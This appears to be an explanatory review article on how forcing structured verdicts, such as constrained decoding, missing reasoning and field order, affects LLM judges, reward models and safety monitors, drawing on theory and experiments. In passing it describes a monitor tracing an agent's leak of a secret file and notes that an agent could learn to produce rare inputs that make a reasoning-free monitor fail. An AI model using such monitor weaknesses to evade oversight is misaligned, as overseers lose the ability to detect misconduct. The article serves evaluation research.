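# Structured verdicts and the judgment of LLM graders and monitors

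## What judges are asked to output, and what can be forced

In what researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge", a developer gives a large language model (LLM) some criteria and something to assess, such as an answer to a question, a pair of competing answers or a log of an AI system's actions, and the model returns an assessment. Researchers call the model a judge or a grader. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) counts the prompt as part of the judge, so one model with two different prompts makes two judges. This convention is useful because most arguments about judges concern the prompt or the software around the model, while the model itself stays the same.

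The most familiar job for a judge is grading. A benchmark may hold thousands of questions with free-form answers, and a judge marks each answer so that researchers can report a percentage. Judges also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A judge that supplies the scores is a reward model. A judge can also work as a monitor, which checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for harm or misconduct. Guard models are monitors trained to label prompts and responses as harmful or harmless, using a very small set of labels. Biskupski and Kleber had to adapt their prompts because Llama Guard 3 uses the labels "safe" and "unsafe", while ShieldGemma and Granite 3 Guardian use "yes" and "no".

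In all these jobs a program reads what the judge wrote and then acts on it, for example by adding one to a total, updating the policy or blocking an action. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, a judge may return a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale, and ordinary software can use all of these except the rationale. Developers therefore force the verdict, the part that software acts on, into a predictable place and form. The worry is that forcing makes the judgment worse, or makes the accompanying explanation less faithful to how the judge reached the verdict. But "forcing a structured verdict" can mean at least five different things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

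### Tokens, probabilities and thinking

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The model then computes the next probabilities from all the text so far, including what it has written itself. So what a judge writes can influence its verdict only if it comes before the verdict. Writing more also means more computation, because the model runs again for every token.

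Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which the model writes separate reasoning before its visible answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, explains that without this reasoning, a model has no room to test an approach, notice a flaw and start again before it commits to an answer. The visible answer may then be a single letter, preceded by long reasoning that the developer never reads.

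### One comparison, five interventions

Suppose a judge is comparing two answers to the question "How many days did February 1900 have in the Gregorian calendar?" Answer A is "29, because 1900 is divisible by 4, so it was a leap year." Answer B is "28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400." B is correct. A judge given no instructions about format might write: "Both answers depend on the leap-year rule. 1900 is a century year and is not divisible by 400, so February had 28 days. The second answer is better."

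A program may need elaborate rules to find a verdict that a person would see at once. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that mark solutions as correct or incorrect, looks first for a boxed word, then a bold one, then a phrase such as "verdict:", and so on through six levels. The last level takes whichever of "correct" and "incorrect" occurs last in the text. Developers would rather have the judge give its verdict in a form that a program can easily find.

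| What the developer does | What the judge might write |
|---|---|
| Requests a format in the prompt | `400 does not divide 1900, so 28 is right. Verdict: [B]` |
| Constrains decoding to a schema | `{"reasoning": "400 does not divide 1900, so 28 is right.", "verdict": "B"}` |
| Removes the written reasoning | `B` |
| Puts the verdict before the explanation | `{"verdict": "B", "reasoning": "400 does not divide 1900, so 28 is right."}` |
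| Limits the verdicts to yes or no ("Is B better than A?") | `400 does not divide 1900, so 28 is right. Verdict: yes` |

The verdict favours B in every row only because these outputs are invented. Experiments have to find out whether it would still favour B after each change.

A prompt can request a format, but the judge may not comply. The prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) is typical. It asks the judge to compare two responses, explain briefly, then write A, B or, for a tie, C in square brackets. Biskupski and Kleber tested four formats on 37 models, checking only whether the output had the right form, not whether the verdict was correct. Models with 1.5 billion parameters or more could reliably put a verdict in brackets or include a JSON object (a plain-text notation for named fields) somewhere in the reply, but few of them consistently returned only the JSON object.

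Constrained decoding forces a model to comply with a required form. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the form. Red Hat (2025) describes how the list of permitted tokens changes as the output grows, since what may follow an opening brace differs from what may follow a field name. The developer usually states the form as a schema, which lists the fields and the values each may take. Serving software can also be stricter. *Structured Outputs*, a page in the documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, describes a "choice" setting that limits the output to exactly one item from a list.

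Suppose that, before writing anything, the judge of the February answers gives probability 0.3 to "A", 0.2 to "B" and 0.5 to words that would open a sentence of reasoning. A constraint that permits only the two letters discards the 0.5 and rescales the rest to 0.6 and 0.4. The readout, the rule that turns the judge's output or probabilities into a verdict, might then take "A", the likelier but wrong letter, or keep 0.6 as a score. A schema doesn't have to cause this problem, since one with a reasoning field would have allowed the judge to write the sentence about century years.

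Products with the same name also differ in what they do to the model. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, turning on the constraint also adds a system prompt that explains the expected format. Fireworks, a company that hosts models, enforces the schema during generation but does not show it to the model unless the developer also puts it in the prompt. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* distinguishes JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields, from enforcement of a whole schema, and warns that the model may invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema. Two experiments on "constrained decoding" may therefore have applied rather different treatments. There are still good reasons to enforce a schema. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much a judge's verdicts vary between runs, recommends it as standard practice, because unreadable replies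 would otherwise contaminate the measurement, and fixed fields let an auditor sort and count thousands of judgments.

Removing the written reasoning is a separate and common decision. The grader prompt in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, ends with an instruction to return just the letter A, B or C "with no text around it". *Cortex* (2026), a paper on model memory, still uses a one-letter instruction to grade SimpleQA answers. Some developers limit the output length instead. *SLMJury* runs its judges with either 10 tokens, enough for one word, or 8,192.

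Enforcing a structured output can also suppress reasoning as a side effect. Fireworks switches reasoning output off when a developer enforces a schema through its interface. Many developers get structured verdicts by forcing a tool call, which requires the model to fill in the arguments of a named function. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, the model then writes no reasoning before the call, even if the prompt asks for it. The newest Claude models reject forced calls. In vLLM, the schema constrains only the final output, not the thinking before it, according to vLLM's *OpenAI Chat Completion Structured Outputs With Reasoning*.

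A one-letter reply is therefore weak evidence that a judge did not deliberate. A verdict-only judge writes no reasoning anywhere. Developers cannot turn thinking off on several current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the old SimpleQA instruction no longer guarantees a verdict-only judge with these models. They can still skip thinking on requests that look simple, so an experimenter who wants to know which items got deliberation has to check each one.

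It is easy to put the fields in the wrong order. The judge writes the sentence about century years before its verdict in the second row of the table, but not in the fourth, where the verdict comes first. If the verdict-first judge had written "A", it would probably have gone on to defend A, perhaps by saying that four divides 1900. Biskupski and Kleber request an explanation field and then an answer field, which is reasoning-first. A question-answering prompt in *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) has the same two fields in the reverse order.

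OpenAI's service writes fields in the order in which the schema lists them. Anthropic's service puts required fields ahead of optional ones, so a developer who lists reasoning first but marks only the verdict as required gets the verdict first. Google's Gemini once sorted fields alphabetically by default, according to documentation quoted in a developer-forum post, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?* Under that rule, a judge would have written "answer" before "explanation" but "reasoning" before "verdict", so the field names would have determined whether it reasoned first.

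Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced that the service now keeps the schema's field order. In its example schema for content moderation, a spam decision opens with a field called "reason" and a not-spam decision with one called "summary". The judge has therefore chosen between spam and not spam as soon as it writes the field's name, even though the explanatory text comes first. Field order and field names matter less if the model has already reasoned before the JSON begins.

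The last intervention limits which verdicts a judge can give. If both February answers had been 28, a judge that could only choose A or B would still have had to pick one, and its choice might reflect only position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it is shown. *TrustJudge* permits a tie. SimpleQA has a third grade, "not attempted", but that grade is for answers that don't commit to a claim, and the grader has no way to report its own doubts.

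*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of the SimpleQA benchmark, graded each response ten times with increased randomness and reviewed the responses whose grades disagreed most. In one case, the reference answer was 200 stars per hour and the model had answered 180. The developers added an acceptable range to the reference answers for numerical questions and kept the three grades.

Limiting judges to a few verdicts can also be a deliberate choice about which errors to accept. In *CLAIMDB*, Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) had a panel of three judges screen machine-written claims with yes-or-no questions, under the instruction "If you are unsure, answer no." An objection from any judge removed the claim. The team was willing to lose good claims to catch bad ones, and the panel caught all four bad claims in a test set of 150. That result is encouraging, but four is a very small number.

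Changing the scale may not change the underlying judgment. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has a model judge the same items with a 1–5 rating and with a categorical label. It tests the hypothesis that a shared internal component evaluates the item and separate components convert the result into each format. If so, the two formats can disagree even when the underlying evaluation is the same.

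In practice, prompts combine these interventions. The short SimpleQA instruction asks for a specific format, no reasoning and one of only three verdicts. If accuracy fell under that prompt, the drop alone wouldn't show which of these requirements caused it.

### What "degrade" could mean

In the plainest sense, a required format harms a judge's verdicts if it lowers accuracy, so that fewer of them match the labels, which people usually supply. The format tax is the judge's accuracy when it answers freely minus its accuracy in the required format, and it is negative if the format helps. The labels can have weaknesses too. For example, a single annotator labelled all 534 entries in Biskupski and Kleber's datasets.

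A judge can also become less consistent, giving different verdicts when someone repeats the question, swaps the two answers or changes the scale. But a judge can be consistent without judging well. For example, one that always picks the first answer shown will give the same verdict each time the question is repeated, and its verdict will change only when someone swaps the answers.

A judge is well calibrated if, among the comparisons where it gives its verdict a probability of 0.8, about 80% of the verdicts are right. Calibration matters most for monitors, where an operator sets a probability threshold above which a person has to review the case.

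Faithfulness is the degree to which a written explanation reflects what determined the verdict. An explanation can be unfaithful even when it is factually correct and the verdict is right. Suppose the judge correctly picks B, but only because B came second, and then writes a true sentence about century years. That sentence doesn't describe why the judge picked B. Thinking mode makes faithfulness harder to check because Anthropic shows developers at most a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model.

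Finally, training on a judge's verdicts may produce a worse policy. The judge's accuracy only roughly predicts this, because scattered errors may partly cancel out over many rewards, while training can find and amplify a rare but systematic error, such as favoring any answer that contains "because".

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish how blocking tokens changes a model's probabilities and which problems a model cannot solve without writing intermediate steps, but not how large these effects are in a trained model on an ordinary judging task. Controlled experiments measure their size, but many use mathematics or question answering, which differ somewhat from a judge's task of comparing two finished answers.

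Benchmark comparisons measure how well judges perform the judging task itself. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges reached 96.5% accuracy on a classification task at default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort. On the ambiguous items, they reached 64.2% at default effort and 64.5% at low effort. Lowering the effort made almost no difference, but low effort still involves some reasoning, so the result doesn't show what happens when judges don't reason at all. Comparisons across different models are even harder to interpret, because the models differ in many ways besides whether they reason.

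Audits trace the verdict from the judge's text into the software and can catch errors that arise after the judge has finished. An accuracy figure would wrongly count these as the judge's mistakes. Tests of explanations change a hint in the prompt or a step in the reasoning, then check whether the verdict and the explanation change accordingly. They can show that an explanation is unfaithful more easily than they can show that it is faithful.

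Training runs are the only direct evidence of what policy a judge's rewards produce. They are expensive, and a difference between two runs may come from the data or the starting model. The cleanest design for studying trained judges is the same-base comparison, which trains the same model on the same dataset, once with reasoning and once without, and changes nothing else.

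## What theory says about masking and missing reasoning

When a developer forces a judge to output a bare verdict, the software blocks tokens that the judge might have written, and the judge loses any reasoning those tokens would have begun. People can easily blame the blocking for damage that the lost reasoning causes. Theorists have studied the two effects separately. They found that blocking tokens is harmless under a few easily stated conditions, but that there are probably some problems that no model of the usual kind can solve without writing intermediate steps.

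### Why blocking tokens does no harm by itself

Write $x$ for the prompt, $R$ for any reasoning the judge has already written, and $s_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the verdict. Constrained decoding blocks the forbidden tokens, a step called masking, and rescales the rest. For each allowed token,

$$P_C(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t})}{Z_t}$$

where $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave to allowed tokens at that step. $Z_t$ is never more than 1, and dividing by such a number cannot make a probability smaller.

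That is most of the proof that Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give for their main theorem. Let $Y^*$ be the correct verdict, written in $T$ tokens. Without a mask, the model writes it with probability $P(Y^* \mid x, R)$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the required form allows $Y^*$, the mask divides each of those probabilities by its own $Z_t$, so

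$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P(Y^* \mid x, R).$$

The expected accuracy on a question is the probability of writing the correct verdict $Y^*$, so masking cannot lower it. Masking raises it if, at any step in writing $Y^*$, the mask removes a token that had nonzero probability. The proof assumes that the prompt and reasoning are the same with and without masking, and that the form allows the correct verdict.

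The theorem is about randomly sampled outputs, but a similar argument works for software that always picks the most likely token. If each token of the correct verdict was already the most likely, removing some of the alternatives doesn't change that.

### The test on eleven models

Nguyen and colleagues divide constraints into three kinds. A format constraint fixes only the output's structure, such as a JSON object whose answer field may hold any text. A validity constraint also limits the answer to values the developer knows are possible, such as whole numbers from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint restricts the model's reasoning.

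They ran eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, all with thinking mode off. Ten solved problems, and the eleventh only extracted answers from other models' reasoning. The problems were school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME 2026), and LastLetter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names, or eight in a harder version.

The format constraint usually made little difference to accuracy when models could reason freely before writing a JSON answer. On LastLetter, it changed average accuracy by at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten models and raised the tenth by 12.9. Adding the validity constraint, which required exactly four letters in the answer, raised accuracy by a further 1.0 to 17.4 points. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", and the validity constraint made it supply the missing letter.

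None of the reported averages on GSM8K or LastLetter fell when the team added format and validity constraints to an otherwise unchanged setup. That agrees with the theorem, though some of the gains came from making replies readable. When Gemma2-9B had to put its reasoning and answer in one JSON object, its accuracy on GSM8K was 0% without the mask and 86.7% with it. This was mainly because only 0.2% of its unmasked replies had counted as readable, rather than because the mask improved its arithmetic.

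The theory guarantees much less about constraints on reasoning. A constraint could reduce accuracy to zero by excluding all good reasoning, or make it perfect by allowing only good reasoning. Real constraints exclude some good and some bad reasoning, so they could raise or lower accuracy. In the experiment, forcing each reply to open with "Let's think step by step" raised Qwen3-1.7B from 75.8% to 77.7% on GSM8K but lowered Qwen3.5-4B from 62.2% to 55.6% on AIME 2026. The AIME scores varied by several points between runs, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

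### Where the theorem stops applying to a judge

Suppose a judge has to choose between answers X and Y. Before writing anything, it gives probability 0.05 to "X", 0.03 to "Y" and 0.92 to words that would begin an explanation. A mask that permits only the two labels divides their probabilities by their sum, 0.08, which gives 0.625 for X and 0.375 for Y. If Y is right, the mask has raised the probability of a correct verdict from 0.03 to 0.375, as the theorem requires. But the same judge might have been right 80% of the time if it had been allowed to reason first.

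Both comparisons are correct. The theorem holds the reasoning $R$ fixed, and here $R$ is empty. It compares a masked judge that writes no explanation with an unmasked one whose explanation counts as a failure to answer. It doesn't compare either with a judge that explains and then answers. The drop from 80% to 37.5% comes from the missing reasoning, not the mask. Prompting the judge to write only a single letter, with no mask, would remove the same reasoning.

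The theorem also covers only accuracy. If a readout recorded 0.625 as the judge's confidence in X, that number would be X's share of the 8% of the original probability that fell on the labels, and the proof doesn't show that this share is well calibrated. How much probability real judges give to their labels at the first token has to be measured.

A judge can also break the condition that the form must allow the correct verdict. This happens when a mask permits only "A" and "B" but the two answers are equally good. In a subtler case, from Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, some models wrapped their JSON in a Markdown code fence, which marks text to be displayed as code. The schema did not allow the fence, so the team counted those replies as failures. They concede that this may seem harsh, since ordinary software often accepts such replies. If a developer's parser accepts the fence, the mask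 blocks an output that would have counted as correct, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The prompt and the mask can also use different labels. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", a task similar to a verdict-only judge's. Limiting the output to those two words left three models' accuracy unchanged and raised the fourth's by 0.2 points. The team then kept the prompt but allowed only substitutes such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Critical". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though a suitable substitute counted as correct. A developer could easily create the same mismatch in a judge, for example by asking for "safe" or "unsafe" in the prompt and enforcing "yes" or "no" in the schema.

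Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, do blame the mask. They measure the distortion at each step as $\log(1/Z_t)$, where $Z_t$, the "feasible mass", is the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens. The distortion is large when that probability is small. They call the sum of the distortions over an output the "projection tax". A model about to write "The answer is 14" gives very little probability to an opening brace, so forcing it to begin a JSON object adds a large amount to the tax at the first token.

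For the judge choosing between X and Y, this measure gives $\log(1/0.08)$, or about 2.5, which is a large distortion. But the mask multiplied both labels' probabilities by 12.5, so the odds between them stayed at five to three. A mask can therefore cause a large distortion by this measure without harming the verdict.

Reddy and colleagues' example seems to fit the missing-reasoning account better than their own account. They asked a model to solve $3(2x-1) = 81$ and forced it to begin a JSON answer at once. It wrote 27, which is the value of $2x-1$, the first intermediate step. The correct answer is 14, and the model gave it when it wrote an unconstrained draft before the JSON. A draft reduces the tax by making the JSON tokens more probable, but it also lets the model work through the problem, so we can't tell from the improvement which of the two mattered.

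They also argue that forcing a model to write an opening it would rarely choose puts it in an unusual context, where its next-token predictions may be worse. The theorem does not rule this out, because the unmasked model in the comparison must write the same opening to be counted as correct. On LastLetter, with constraints enforced in both cases, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% when its reasoning had to go inside the JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompt and output format, not to masking. Whichever is responsible, the loss of accuracy matters to a developer choosing a format.

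### Masking one step at a time

A mask checks whether the output can still be completed in a permitted way, but it doesn't account for how likely the model is to complete it that way. When verdicts are longer than one token, masking can therefore change their relative odds.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-token example with the letters a and b. The version below keeps its numbers but replaces the letters with a monitor's labels. The monitor may answer only "not harmful" or "harmful". Its first token is "not" with probability 0.9, but the next would nearly always be "sure".

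| What the monitor might write | Its own probability | After masking each step | After discarding invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not sure" | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| "not harmful" | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.083 |
| "harmful" | 0.099 | 0.1 | 0.917 |
| "harmful" and further text | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The mask blocks nothing at the first token, because "not" and "harmful" can both begin a permitted label. The monitor writes "not" 90% of the time. At the second token, the mask blocks "sure" and forces "harmful", which had a probability of only 0.01 after "not". The monitor therefore reports "not harmful" 90% of the time, although without the mask it would usually have answered "not sure", and would have answered "harmful" about eleven times as often as "not harmful".

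The last column shows the result of conditioning on the whole output, which preserves the model's original odds between the permitted labels. One way to do this is rejection sampling, in which software samples complete outputs from the model until one is valid. Only 10.8% of outputs are valid here, so this takes about nine attempts on average.

The example is consistent with the theorem. If "harmful" is the correct label, masking raises the chance that the model outputs it from 0.099 to 0.1. But every invalid output counts as wrong in the theorem, and a developer might instead retry until the label is valid. Compared with retrying, masking lowers accuracy from 92% to 10%. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on how the software would otherwise handle an invalid output.

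The distortion can grow with longer outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes five random binary digits under a rule that permits only 00000 and strings beginning with 1. Each of the 17 permitted strings should have probability 1/17, but masking produces 00000 half the time, because half of the model's outputs start with 0 and 00000 is the only permitted string that starts with 0.

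Software cannot in general avoid the problem by computing the right probabilities. Pachet and Roy (2026) prove this in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, even for a rule that only fixes the output's length. Their proof uses a model that writes random values for the variables of a logical formula and stops immediately afterwards only if those values make the formula true. The probability that the output has exactly that length is then the share of all assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing this probability would therefore give the number of solutions to any such formula. Counting those solutions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every counting problem whose individual solutions are easy to check.

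Some methods approximately correct the distortion that masking causes. Özgü and colleagues train a small predictor to estimate how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid output, and use it to adjust the masked probabilities. On average, this brought the results four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking alone did, at no more than 1.25 times the running time. Lipkin and colleagues generate several partial outputs at once and drop those that the mask has pushed onto improbable paths. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) does the same, with a better method for proposing the next token. All three teams tested their corrections on tasks such as database queries, not on verdicts.

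Judges mostly don't need such methods. If every permitted label is a single token and nothing else has to follow, masking and retrying give the same odds, as in the five-to-three example with X and Y. With longer labels, a developer can get much the same protection by choosing ones whose first tokens differ from each other and from anything else the judge is likely to write. For example, the labels "safe" and "harmful" would have avoided the problem with "not".

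### What a short answer cannot compute

Suppose a monitor must decide from a long log whether the contents of a secret file could have ended up in an email. Among thousands of unrelated operations, an agent copied the file into a note, merged the note into a report and attached part of the report to a message. The monitor's task is an example of graph reachability, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links.

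*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses reachability to show what a model loses when it can write only a final answer. The proof relies on TC0, the class of problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve. These circuits are made of simple logic gates, including threshold gates, which check whether at least a set number of their inputs are on. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the input, but the depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same however long the input is. Such a circuit can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence.

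A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is limited to a fixed number of layers each time it computes a token. A longer prompt gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers. Earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one such computation is within TC0, assuming the precision of the model's numbers grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

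If a grammar, the set of rules defining permitted outputs, allows only finitely many answers, there is a longest one, of $N$ tokens. If computing one token takes a circuit of depth $C$, computing the whole output takes depth at most $N \times C$. That is still a constant, so the masked model can solve only problems in TC0. Graph reachability is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic computer can solve with very little memory. So no such model can answer reachability questions correctly for inputs of every size unless TC0 and NL are equal, and complexity theorists widely believe that they are not.

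Writing intermediate steps removes the limit, because each new token becomes input to the next computation. With enough written steps, some transformer can carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, finishes in a polynomial number of steps. Banerjee and colleagues restore this ability by replacing the grammar $G$, which permits only an answer, with $R_M\,G$, which permits a string of reasoning symbols followed by an answer. In their construction, each reasoning symbol records the Turing machine's state, what it read and wrote, and how it moved in one step. The new grammar lets the model write as many of these symbols as it needs and still guarantees that the output ends with a permitted answer.

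Real models don't reason in Turing-machine symbols, so the practical algorithm, CRANE, is looser. The prompt teaches the model to put expressions between the markers << and >>. The software enforces the grammar only from the opening marker to the closing one, and the model writes freely before and after. A judge could work the same way, discussing two answers freely and then giving its verdict between markers, where the grammar allows only "A" or "B".

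Banerjee and colleagues also tested nine models, with and without masks and reasoning, on mathematical word problems that had variables instead of numbers. When models wrote only the final expression, masked and unmasked accuracy differed by at most two points for eight of the nine models, and the ninth did five points better with the mask. CRANE beat masked answers without reasoning by 3 to 18 points. It also beat reasoning without a mask by 2 to 10 points, partly because fewer of its expressions had syntax errors.

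The paper describes its result as a limit on constrained decoding, but the proof depends only on the length of the output, so it applies equally to a judge that writes a single letter without a mask. The result does not cover a schema with an open-ended reasoning field, since that permits infinitely many outputs. The proof also concerns how problems scale, so it cannot show that a particular judge will fail on a particular log, which might be short enough for the model's layers to handle.

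In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. They prove that a model whose reasoning is erased before it answers cannot exceed this ceiling, however it was trained. Replacing the reasoning with filler text or a restatement of the question doesn't help, because neither carries forward the intermediate results. In tests on the mathematics problem sets MATH-500 and AIME, erasing open models' reasoning lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. They also prove that once the reasoning is complete, a fixed-depth computation can read the answer off it as accurately as the model itself does. This suggests that forcing a one-token verdict after free reasoning need not discard any of the step-by-step computation.

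These tests involve solving problems, and judging is often easier. An answer may already show its working, and a judge can check in parallel whether each line follows from the one before. If the answer is only a number, the judge may have to solve the problem itself. So losing its own written reasoning probably hurts a judge more when the answer's working is missing or has large gaps than when the solution is fully worked.

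### Reasoning adds computation but no information

There is a good argument on the other side. A judge produces its reasoning from the prompt alone, so the reasoning can't contain any evidence that the prompt lacked. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, puts this in the language of information theory. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ the true label and $R$ the generated reasoning, then

$$I(Y; R \mid X) = 0,$$

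which means that for anyone who already has the input, reading the reasoning reveals nothing more about the true label. This remains so if the judge samples its reasoning at random, because the randomness has nothing to do with the label.

*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies the same result to diagnosing pupils' mistakes in algebra. Sometimes two misconceptions lead to the same wrong answer. A model that sees only the problem and the answer cannot tell which misconception the pupil has, even if it writes a longer analysis, but asking the pupil another question might help. A monitor is in the same position if a log records that an agent deleted a file but not what the agent had been told to do. More reasoning might even make the verdict look better founded than it is, though the theorem doesn't establish whether that happens.

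The argument is weaker than it may seem, and Na calls it "real but weak". It would be decisive for a judge with unlimited computing power, which could extract everything from the input at once, but an actual judge has a fixed number of layers. The log with the secret file contains all the information needed to trace the copies, yet a model may be unable to use it without writing down where the contents went at each stage. The equation still gives zero in that case. The argument also assumes that the judge has no other sources of information. A judge that can run code or search the web while it reasons may learn something not in the prompt.

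So whether a judgment needs reasoning depends on how many dependent steps it takes. Na argues that safety moderation needs few because it is a labelling decision with a handful of possible outcomes. But a small number of outcomes is not enough, since reachability has only two and still takes many dependent steps. Moderation would be easy because a harmful request often contains the evidence that it is harmful, in a form a model can recognise in a single pass. Checking a short answer against a reference is probably similar. Tracing data through a log or grading an unexplained numerical answer takes more dependent steps.

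A task that no fixed-depth circuit solves completely may still be easy on most inputs. He et al. distinguish such tasks from ones where every fixed-depth circuit fails on a substantial share of inputs. On the easier kind, a model without reasoning can get close to perfect accuracy and fail only on rare inputs. A benchmark of typical cases could then show almost no loss from removing a judge's reasoning, even if an agent could learn to produce the rare inputs that make a monitor fail.

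## Experiments on format and reasoning outside judging

Most experiments on required formats use mathematics or logic problems, because a program can check the answers. Their results conflict, mainly because changing the format usually changes other things too, such as the length of the prompt, the room for reasoning and which replies the scorer can read.

### The dispute of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The models answered in free text, in a format that the prompt requested, in JSON mode, or in free text that they then converted to a set format. On the reasoning tasks, accuracy usually fell as the format restrictions tightened. JSON mode did worst in most cases, while the two-step conversion nearly matched free text. On classification, JSON mode was competitive with free text and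 sometimes beat it, for example when Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose among 49 possible diagnoses. The team suggested that limiting the possible answers had prevented mistakes in choosing one.

Some of the reasoning loss came from the order of the fields more than from JSON syntax. On LastLetter, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the answer before the reason, so the model in effect answered without reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on GSM8K when the prompt asked for JSON without naming the fields, and 23.4% when the prompt named them. But about 60% of its JSON replies on GSM8K failed to parse, so parsing failures may explain more of this drop than arithmetic errors do.

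Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* (November 2024) that the prompts were unequal. The rebuttal's publisher, .txt, sells software for constrained decoding and so had a stake in the answer, but the objection is easy to check. One JSON-mode prompt for LastLetter required the model to use "the tool" without describing any tool or mentioning JSON.

Kurt wrote a new LastLetter prompt that showed the JSON fields and a worked example, and ran it on Llama 3 8B with and without a mask. The model scored 73% without the mask and 77% with it. In similar re-runs, scores rose from 77% to 78% with the mask on GSM8K, and from 41% to 44% on a task about tracking shuffled objects. These gains are small, since four points on 150 LastLetter questions is six answers. The unmasked run also used a prompt that asked for JSON, so the comparison suggests that the mask did no harm but can't show whether asking for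 JSON lowered the score.

Kurt also scored one set of recorded free-text replies in three ways. The share marked correct was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues had used to extract answers, and 61% with a looser set of patterns. An experimenter could therefore make a typical accuracy loss from structured output appear or disappear just by changing the parser.

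### Request or mask

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of the request and the mask separately by comparing free-form answers, answers to a prompt that requested a format, and answers to the same prompt with a mask. It tested ten models on competition math problems (MATH-500), graduate science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The required formats had a place for reasoning before the answer. Thinking mode was off in the main comparison.

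All six open models lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 points without a mask and by 2.3 to 8.7 points with one. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of open model, task and format, and in 36 of those 39 the request alone was enough to produce it. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Adding the mask raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%.

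Asking for JSON can lower accuracy even when the JSON has a reasoning field, and one reason may be that models tend to reason less when filling in a field. The structured reply was shorter than the free one in 71% of pairs, and the median difference over all pairs was 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the format had shortened or lengthened the reply the most. This is only a correlation, but it fits that explanation. Scoring errors also accounted for some of the apparent loss. When the team replaced the program that scored MATH-500 with an LLM judge, the average loss there fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, because the program had missed correct answers in unfamiliar markup.

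Newer closed models mostly avoided this loss. Without a mask, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano all scored 1 to 3 points higher on average with a required format than without one, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. However, when the software used a mask to enforce XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON did not cause such a drop. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model only for JSON.

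In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on running and evaluating models, Verma (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the request and the mask. Verma ran three open models on 200 GSM8K problems with thinking mode off, five times each.

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
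| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The request raised two models' scores and lowered Llama's by 3.4 points. Adding the mask then lowered the three models' scores by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points. Verma treats the enforced result for gpt-oss-20b as noisy, so the evidence against the mask comes mostly from Llama.

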